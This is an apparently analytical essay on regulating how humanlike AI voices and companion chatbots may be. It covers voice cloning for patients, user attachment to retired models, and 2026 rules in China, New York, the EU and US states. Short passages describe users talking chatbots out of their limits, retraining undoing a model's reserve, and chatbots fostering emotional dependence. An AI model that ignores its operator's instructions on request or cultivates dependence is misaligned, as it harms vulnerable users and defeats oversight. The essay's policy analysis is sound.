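These were recordings, not AI. A voice clone could answer a resident's questions, which might comfort her more, but it could also tell a widow that her husband is on his way home. *Alzheimer's disease*, an essay on the ethics of dementia care, says that even in advanced stages people often still sense whether the person speaking to them is authentic. If so, an imperfect clone could upset someone who cannot understand why it sounds wrong. Limiting the fidelity of voice clones would deprive these residents of a benefit that nobody has demonstrated, and the limit could still allow ordinary recordings.

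### Dubbing, teaching and company in old age

A voice clone can dub an actor's lines in the actor's own voice, in a language the actor has never learned. This kind of dubbing depends on a close likeness, so even a moderate cap on fidelity would defeat its purpose. The actor and the studio would lose, while local dubbing actors would keep more of their work. As with replicas in films, contracts are a better way to handle this dispute than a cap.

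Most teaching needs less fidelity. Viewers in Baake and colleagues' experiment trusted realistic presenters slightly more than cartoon ones, but that does not necessarily mean they learned more from them. Language lessons are an exception, since pupils need to hear natural pronunciation.

Isolated older people have a stronger claim, but much of what they value does not depend on how closely the AI resembles a person. Yang (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in north-east China who talks to a smart speaker every day. She likes that it never becomes impatient when she repeats a question or fumbles for words. A plainer voice could be just as patient, if she could hear it clearly. *Psychiatric Times* suggests that chatbots can also help older people keep track of appointments and medicines, where being reliable matters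 more than being charming.

In an Irish study described in the review of long-term care, ten residents with an average age of 83 used a companion robot called MARIO and went on to interact more with staff, relatives and one another. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the robot caused the change, let alone whether a more humanlike robot would have worked better or worse.

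Some isolated people would still miss a warm manner. In the UK trial, warmer chatbots lifted mood slightly and the effect faded over the month, but that trial recruited from the general public. A small lift each evening could matter much more to someone who speaks to nobody else all day.

### Who controls the likeness

Barry is the person his clone imitates, and he decides what it says and benefits from it. If a scammer made the same clone from the same interview, it would have the same similarity score, so a cap on fidelity would restrict both clones or neither. A rule about who controls the voice can restrict the scammer's clone and still allow Barry's.

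Some likenesses should be allowed even though they don't serve the person imitated. The voice a patient hears in psychosis may resemble a real person, perhaps someone who abused them. An avatar of that person doesn't benefit the person imitated, who still has no good claim to prevent its use in a private therapy session. The patient isn't seeking a substitute for that person either, since the therapy is meant to weaken the voice's hold on the patient.

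Recordings of relatives played to people with dementia can replace those relatives, depending on how they are used. A daughter who records a message wants to help her mother, but the nursing home also benefits if residents are quieter. Playing the recording at three in the morning does not replace the daughter, who would have been asleep. If the family starts to rely on it instead of visiting on Sundays, it has replaced her, even though she consented to the recording.

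A commercial AI companion usually doesn't imitate a particular person. Users enjoy its human likeness, and the company earns more if they stay. Because there is no imitated person to protect, a decision to limit that likeness should consider only the effects on users and the people in their lives.

### Whether exemptions could spare those who need a likeness

If exemptions from a fidelity limit depend on purpose, a speech aid is easy to exempt because it carries one person's words to another and does not hold a conversation of its own. "Companionship" or "wellbeing" would be a poor ground for exemption, since almost any companion app could claim it.

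Even a well-drafted exemption may not help if companies withdraw more than the law requires. China's rules of July 2026 exempt services for work, education and research. Yet Yang reports that major platforms, including Doubao and Qwen, suspended many kinds of customised AI characters around the time the rules took effect. These included virtual partners and recreations of the dead, but users had also been able to give a character a professional field, so some people probably lost a useful assistant.

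A provider could limit fidelity by user, allowing close voice clones only for people with a relevant diagnosis. ElevenLabs already checks for something similar, as it gave Barry free access because of his illness. But his first symptom appeared in 2008 and doctors did not settle on a diagnosis until late 2015, so a strict rule would have made him wait seven years while his speech got worse. He advises others to record early.

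It would be better to let anyone clone their own voice for their own speech, whether or not they are ill. The provider would have to check that the voice belongs to the customer, usually by asking the customer to read a sentence aloud and comparing it with the recording. This could fail for someone like Barry, whose present speech no longer resembles his old interviews. The interviews alone wouldn't prove his identity, because an impostor might have them too. A speech pathologist who knows the patient could vouch for him in such cases.

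Avatar therapy can be upsetting, so people should have it under clinical supervision, not alone with an app. Trained therapists already deliver it. Opper and colleagues describe a trial in which 52 of 140 patients were more troubled by hearing voices during the early sessions, although this gradually eased. The researchers judged that five hospital admissions and one case of self-harm were potentially related to the treatment.

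Clinical supervision is a poor fit for everyday speech. Barry found his speech pathologist's help essential in setting up the voice, but he should not need her permission to use it at dinner. Isolated older people often have no clinician involved. Requiring one for an exemption would exclude many of them, but exempting people because they are lonely would lift the caps for those the caps are supposed to protect.

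Exemptions could spare most people who need their own voice, and most patients in avatar therapy, from the limits. They cannot do the same for people who use AI for companionship, because the same person may both benefit and be at risk.

### Taking a likeness away from people who are attached

A cap imposed after users have become attached also harms them. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a Replika user named Butterworth who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and "married" it in the app. In February 2023 it suddenly began to rebuff him because the company had removed erotic role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a case study in which users treated this change as equivalent to their companion's death, even though the app was still running.

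Something similar happened to a general-purpose assistant in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company brought the old model back within days. OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, so attached users experienced something close to a cap, even though the company had not presented the change simply as one. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend and reported crying all morning.

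Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment. Many users objected to having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Posts that described a loss of choice were more likely to mention users' rights. Lai concludes that being forced to switch turned private complaints into a collective protest.

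Nine days of posts can show that these complaints appeared together, but not that one caused the other. The posts also came from 381 accounts that all used the protest's hashtag, so they do not show how many ChatGPT users were upset.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same hashtag until March 2026 and used a language model to classify 61,846 posts. By then users had more to object to. From September 2025, ChatGPT could override the user's choice of model mid-conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. Users' reasons for wanting to keep it included the value of a long relationship, doubts that newer models could adequately replace it, and a belief that OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable.

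Users often complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint clinically and rejected it. People attached to a model may miss its habits and turns of phrase, which an empathy rating would not capture. A developer could therefore keep a chatbot's empathy rating the same and still distress its users by changing how it talks.

### Setting limits before release, or in stages

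The simplest way to avoid this distress is to set the limit before release, when nobody has anything to lose. Waiting also makes the limit harder to impose. The same paper reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, and OpenAI did reverse its decision. A company that wants to avoid limits could benefit from letting users become attached first.

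Setting a limit early requires tests that last for weeks and include likely heavy users, because a single session can miss a chatbot's effects.

A developer could apply the cap only to new customers of an existing product. Replika did roughly this when it restored a removed feature for existing customers. This spares existing customers a sudden loss, but it leaves the most attached users unprotected, possibly for years.

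Another option is to phase the cap in. Wu points to a practice from software engineering, in which developers mark a feature for removal, keep it working while they warn people and describe alternatives, and then withdraw it. Lai cites evidence that people adapt better to changes in online services when they can opt in. A companion app could announce several months ahead that it will adopt a plainer manner, and let each user choose when to switch before the deadline.

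Some users grieve even when a change is announced in advance. Psychiatric Times reports that when Character.AI phased out teenagers' access to open-ended chat, young users still filled forums with panic about losing "the only 'person' who listens". OpenAI's two weeks' notice was probably too short for someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year. None of these episodes had a comparison group, so it is unclear how much a longer transition would help. But they are a good reason to avoid changing a chatbot's manner in the middle of an emotional conversation, when the user is most likely to feel rejected.

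If ElevenLabs made its clones less faithful, Barry would lose his voice a second time, even if the change were phased in over six months. Before a similarity limit takes effect, the provider should identify the banked voices among its existing clones and exempt them.

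## How limits are written into rules and kept

Governments adopted or proposed several limits on human-like AI in 2026, but few concern voices or faces. A rule can restrict an AI's appearance, its behaviour, the purpose its developer designs it for, or who may use it. Most of the new rules restrict behaviour, and they mainly protect minors.

| Rule | Appearance | Behaviour | Purpose | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
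| China's companion rules (in force) | AI label only | No fostering of dependence that damages relationships | No aim of replacing social interaction | Further limits for under-18s |
| China's digital-human rules (draft) | Label, and consent from the person copied | No virtual intimacy with minors | – | Mostly everyone |
| New York's S9051B (from January 2027) | – | Twelve forbidden features | – | Anyone not shown to be an adult |
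| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | – | No simulated relationships likely to cause dependence | – | Anyone not shown to be over 18 |
| Twelve US state laws | AI disclosure only | Varies by state | – | Mostly minors |

### China's ban on aiming to replace people

In April 2026 five Chinese agencies published interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. An AI homework tutor that became a pupil's confidant would presumably be covered.

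Under the measures, providers may not make replacing social interaction a goal of their service, or pander to users so much that it causes dependence and damages their real relationships. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. Adults may still have a virtual partner, and the measures encourage companionship services for older people.

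The draft of December 2025 would also have banned services from imitating elderly users' relatives. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of all 32 articles, contains no such ban. The final text requires only guidance, clear risk warnings and prompt help for older users, and it doesn't explain the change. A widow may therefore talk to a replica of her husband. If a family used a replica to hide a son's death from his grandmother, that would still conflict with the rule that providers must tell users they are dealing with an AI. Regulators may have wanted to prevent the deception without forbidding the replica, though this is a guess.

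The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, authorities can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for refusing to correct a violation or committing a serious one, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Services must undergo a safety assessment when they reach 100,000 monthly users, and at that size the maximum fine is two yuan per user. The greater threats to companies are that authorities can suspend new registrations or shut a service down, and that app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

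A separate draft from April 2026 covers digital humans, which are virtual figures that appear online. According to Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026), the draft would require prominent labels, forbid using someone's personal information to create a figure without their consent, and ban virtual intimate relationships with minors. The regulator took public comments until 6 May. Even this draft would not limit how lifelike a company could make a labelled figure.

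### New York's list of forbidden behaviour

New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that operators may not provide to minors. Several of them are forms of imitation or adaptivity:

- suggesting that the AI is human, is alive or experiences human emotions;
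- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure;
- presenting output as the AI's own opinions or emotional appeals;
- flattering the user;
- asking about the user's emotions, or commenting on them, beyond a direct response to a prompt;
- using what the user revealed about their health, well-being or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

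Other items cover sexual content, deceiving users about the AI's lack of sentience, encouraging secrecy or isolation, and promoting suicide. The state's attorney general can add more features by regulation.

The first item would apparently prevent a chatbot from posing as a child's dead mother, and probably from playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson. But the list does not limit how human a voice sounds or how realistic a face looks, so a chatbot could speak to a twelve-year-old in a perfectly human voice as long as it did not claim to have feelings.

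The law covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, so it can apply to general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. It exempts customer-service, research and technical tools that cannot talk about anything else. Operators must restrict the features for every user unless they have used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult, and a user's own statement that they are over 18 is not normally enough. Adults who want a warmer chatbot may therefore face age checks (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*).

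Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum that show how blunt the rule could be. Telling a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could count as encouragement or as illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar the next, the law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn them.

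The allergy example is a serious objection because memory did little to increase attachment in the short trials with adults. Children's privacy is a better reason for the rule, but protecting it would not require withholding a safety warning.

### Europe's test of likely dependence

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* states that the aim is to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

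The proposal is narrower than that. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that it would forbid companions and general chatbots accessible to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would not forbid emotional engagement as such. By default, systems could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations except where safety requires it, an exception that should allow the peanut warning.

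The obligations would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that authorities that already supervise the EU's AI Act would enforce them. A company might also have to answer to consumer-protection and data-protection authorities for the same feature.

### What the American states have in common

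By September 2026, twelve US states, including New York, had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and require operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to help. Ten add protections for minors, such as measures against sexual content, manipulation and emotional dependence. Nine of the laws don't take effect until 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice.

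A few states go further. Washington will require providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to users of any age. Connecticut will forbid a company from offering minors a companion bot if the company could reasonably foresee that the bot was capable of certain harmful interactions. That standard is hard to meet because a language model can produce almost any sentence.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require procedures for escalating repeated or severe signs of a crisis. A company needs some record of earlier sessions to notice repeated signs, which is hard to reconcile with New York's limit on memory. New York's text does not expressly permit a separate safety system that keeps such a record.

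Congress has considered similar measures. The CHATBOT Act, introduced in April 2026, focuses on parental controls, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. A House bill from July would require developers to regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026). JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends regulating design features rather than content and reviewing the effects of any law after it passes. Such a review would be wise, because little is known about how these features affect children.

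### Limits without numbers

Neither China's measures nor New York's law sets a numerical limit on how closely an AI may imitate a person, such as a maximum similarity between a synthetic voice and the voice it copies. Roeingh describes no such limit in the KIDS Act, and Tobey and colleagues describe none in the state laws. The numbers in these rules are mostly ages, hours and counts of users. An earlier text of S. 3062, a US Senate bill, included the phrase "adaptive, human-like responses", but only to define which chatbots the bill covered.

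Leaving a numerical limit out of rules on a chatbot's manner seems sensible, because the CompanionSim results suggest that a company could lower its score by adding the behaviour that regulators want to prevent. A numerical limit would be more workable for copies of a particular voice, but China's digital-human draft relies on consent for those, as actors' contracts do.

Technical standards may still set numerical limits. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute called for standards to support the Chinese measures, as reported in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The measures also encourage companies to try out their services in an official testing environment.

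### What a regulator would have to prove

China's ban on aiming to replace social interaction comes closest to the purpose of a cap, but it may be the hardest rule to enforce because few companies would write down such an aim. A developer can truthfully say that it wants to comfort lonely people or earn money, and that any loss of human contact is a side effect. A regulator would need indirect evidence, such as advertising that presents an AI as better than a boyfriend, or internal tests in which managers chose the version that kept users from logging off.

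Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Economic Information Daily, expects the measures to move companies away from maximising immersion and engagement. The measures might do this even if there are few convictions, because companies must describe their safeguards in an assessment. But Chen made the prediction within two weeks of the measures taking effect.

To enforce China's ban on fostering dependence, the regulator has to link a service's excessive pandering to dependence and damaged relationships, rather than prove its aims. Researchers with hundreds of volunteers have struggled to establish whether chatbots reduce human contact, so proving that one service does would be difficult. The case might be clearer if a single user's messages showed, for example, a chatbot repeatedly urging her to stop seeing her sister.

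New York's attorney general would usually need only a transcript to show a violation. Investigators could open an account without proving they were adults, talk to the chatbot and record whether it claimed to miss them. The law allows civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each affected child as one violation, penalties for a fault that affected 1,000 children could reach $25 million.

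The drawback is that an output can be illegal without doing harm. The law covers what a feature does "at any point" in an interaction, so a single unexpected sentence might be enough. Brinsa contrasts this with California's *SB 1119*, which generally requires "reasonable measures" and adds risk assessments and independent audits. The committee version of the bill also allowed harmed children to sue. California's approach is fairer to a careful company that has one bad result, but it could also excuse a company whose chatbot is less safe than its paperwork suggests.

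### Testing for dependence that appears slowly

Roeingh describes an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks dangerous, and any harm would come from months of them, so an inspector who read only one evening's transcript would miss it.

The KIDS Act would require providers to assess the risk before release and monitor it afterwards. A short test before release is not enough, because a single conversation can miss effects that appear over a month.

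A proper test would also have to be large. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, signs of developing dependency had an average rate of 23% and were about 4.3 percentage points more common with warmer chatbots. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need to follow about 3,000 people for a month, split evenly between two groups. A large company could run such a test, but it might have changed the model by the time the results came in.

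These rules are also meant to protect children, but the month-long trials recruited only adults. An ethics committee would probably refuse to let researchers assign thousands of ten-year-olds to a chatbot suspected of making them dependent. It would be easier to defend a trial in which companies assigned children to a version less humanlike than the current product. After release, companies could watch for children who talk late at night or repeatedly try to leave, but usage records contain no information about the children's friendships.

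The KIDS Act would exempt micro and small enterprises from its monitoring requirement, which they might not be able to afford. But a small company can use someone else's model to build a companion that acts intensely attached to its users.

### What happens inside companies

Someone at the company has to turn a phrase such as "simulates a relationship" into instructions for engineers. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is hard. The researchers, all from Google, held seven focus groups in late 2023 with 30 US technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy analysts.

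Participants had no shared idea of what made an AI human-like. Some cited its fluent conversation, others its humour or its ability to do sophisticated work, and one thought ChatGPT's comma errors made it seem more human. An engineer asked how anyone could write guidelines for a human-like AI when being human was so hard to define. Participants also said their employers offered little usable guidance. One policy worker had been rewriting internal processes almost weekly, and an engineer noted that guidelines for one version of a model might not apply to the next.

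They still felt pressure from their superiors to adopt generative AI. One designer had to argue against her superiors' assumptions using the company's own research, which found that users had little interest in human-like output. So the commercial pressure to make AI human-like does not always come from customers.

The study is evidence about the technology industry in general more than about the companies that train the leading models, because only four of the 30 participants worked on training models. The interviews are also three years old, and employers have had time to write better guidance since. But the study supports rules that name specific behaviours, because an engineer can follow "do not claim to have missed the user" far more easily than "be less human-like".

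Some developers have chosen such limits themselves. Díaz and colleagues mention that Anthropic decided not to have its chatbot Claude apologise. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 would reduce unhealthy emotional reliance, and Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from minors. A company can adopt such a policy faster than a legislature can pass a law, and can correct it if it proves clumsy.

A company can also back down, as OpenAI and Replika's maker did when users attached to their chatbots objected. Brinsa adds that a written policy against flattering children is poor evidence of what a chatbot told a particular child. Outsiders cannot know whether a company has kept to its policies unless it publishes regular tests of its chatbots' behaviour.

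### Open models and users who undo the limit

New York's law applies to whoever "provides" a covered AI to a user. A company that runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, as a companion service is clearly a provider. It is less clear whether anyone is a provider when a seventeen-year-old downloads the model and runs it on his own computer. The developer published the files but did not operate the companion, and the law was almost certainly not meant to treat the teenager as his own provider. China's measures may also leave a gap, because according to Latham & Watkins they are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

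Developers could train a model to be more reserved before releasing it, but other people can undo that training. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky retrained a small model to sound less human in a few hours, and making it sound more human would presumably be about as easy. A law aimed at providers therefore cannot stop a determined hobbyist, but it may still limit what most children use, since they get their apps from their phone's app store.

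Users of commercial services can also try to talk a chatbot out of its limits. New York's ban on personal opinions applies to "prompted or unprompted" output, so an operator cannot use a child's request as an excuse. Relying on a written instruction would be risky for an operator, because users can get a model to ignore an instruction much more easily than they can undo steering. The KIDS Act does not expressly address training, although Roeingh notes that a chatbot's agreeable manner comes partly from it.

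Users can easily get around even a well-built limit, for example by using a parent's account. But a limit does not have to stop everyone to be useful. A default that most users never change could affect millions of conversations.

### Competition towards human-likeness

A company that limits how closely its chatbot imitates a person, when its rivals don't, may lose customers to one that offers a warmer, more engaging chatbot. Two companies might both prefer that neither of their chatbots simulate affection for teenagers, yet each has a reason to introduce the feature if the other doesn't.

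A law that binds both companies removes that reason, which is the best argument for making caps compulsory. The law works only if regulators also enforce it against smaller and foreign competitors. Otherwise, users could move from a large company that employs safety staff to an obscure app that has none.

Companies also try to influence the rules. The New York law's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, acknowledged significant opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warned that the law could restrict tutoring, homework help and coding tools, and that its vague language raised free-speech concerns. These companies have an interest in weaker rules, but they are right that "flattery" and "personal opinions" are vague. A court may have to decide whether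 a state can forbid a chatbot from telling a teenager that her essay is good.

### Labels, age limits and reminders

Other safeguards, such as labels, are easier to write into rules than caps are. A label costs a company little, and an inspector can check it in seconds. It helps people who might otherwise mistake a machine for a person, but does much less about attachment. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, advises against relying on warning labels to educate users about harms.

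**Age limits** fit the argument for caps better because children are less able to judge how a simulated friendship will affect them. But operators have to check everyone's age to restrict children without also restricting adults. New York requires operators to offer at least one way of checking age that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and to delete the information after the check. ITIF opposes universal checks and prefers flags that identify child users, together with parental controls.

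Parental controls depend on parents knowing what their children do. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a June survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, whereas parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. The KIDS Act would set a minimum age for social media but treat chatbots differently, so many of these children would keep using chatbots. Restrictions on how chatbots behave would then matter more than under an outright ban.

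**Usage reminders** are the weakest protection against displacement. China requires one after every two hours of continuous use, and New York and Washington require one every three hours, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour and fifty minutes every evening would spend 55 hours a month with it and never see the Chinese reminder. A reminder may help a person who has lost track of time, but it does little for someone who has nobody else to talk to. Time limits would at least force a break, but ITIF advises against regulating them.

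Unlike the other safeguards, caps can limit the conversation itself, but they are also the hardest to define and the most likely to remove something a user values. They are easiest to define for behaviour that serves the company at the user's expense, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. China's measures require a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbid it to prolong the conversation to keep them there, which an inspector can test by saying goodbye to the service.
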